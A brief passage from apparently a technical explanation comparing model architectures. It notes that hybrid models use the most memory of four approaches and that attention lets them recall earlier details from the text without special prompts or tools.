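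Hybrids use by far the most memory of the four, but they need no special prompt, tool or record of correct searches. Attention looks up earlier tokens at every step, so the model can use a detail from the text even when nobody has asked about it.
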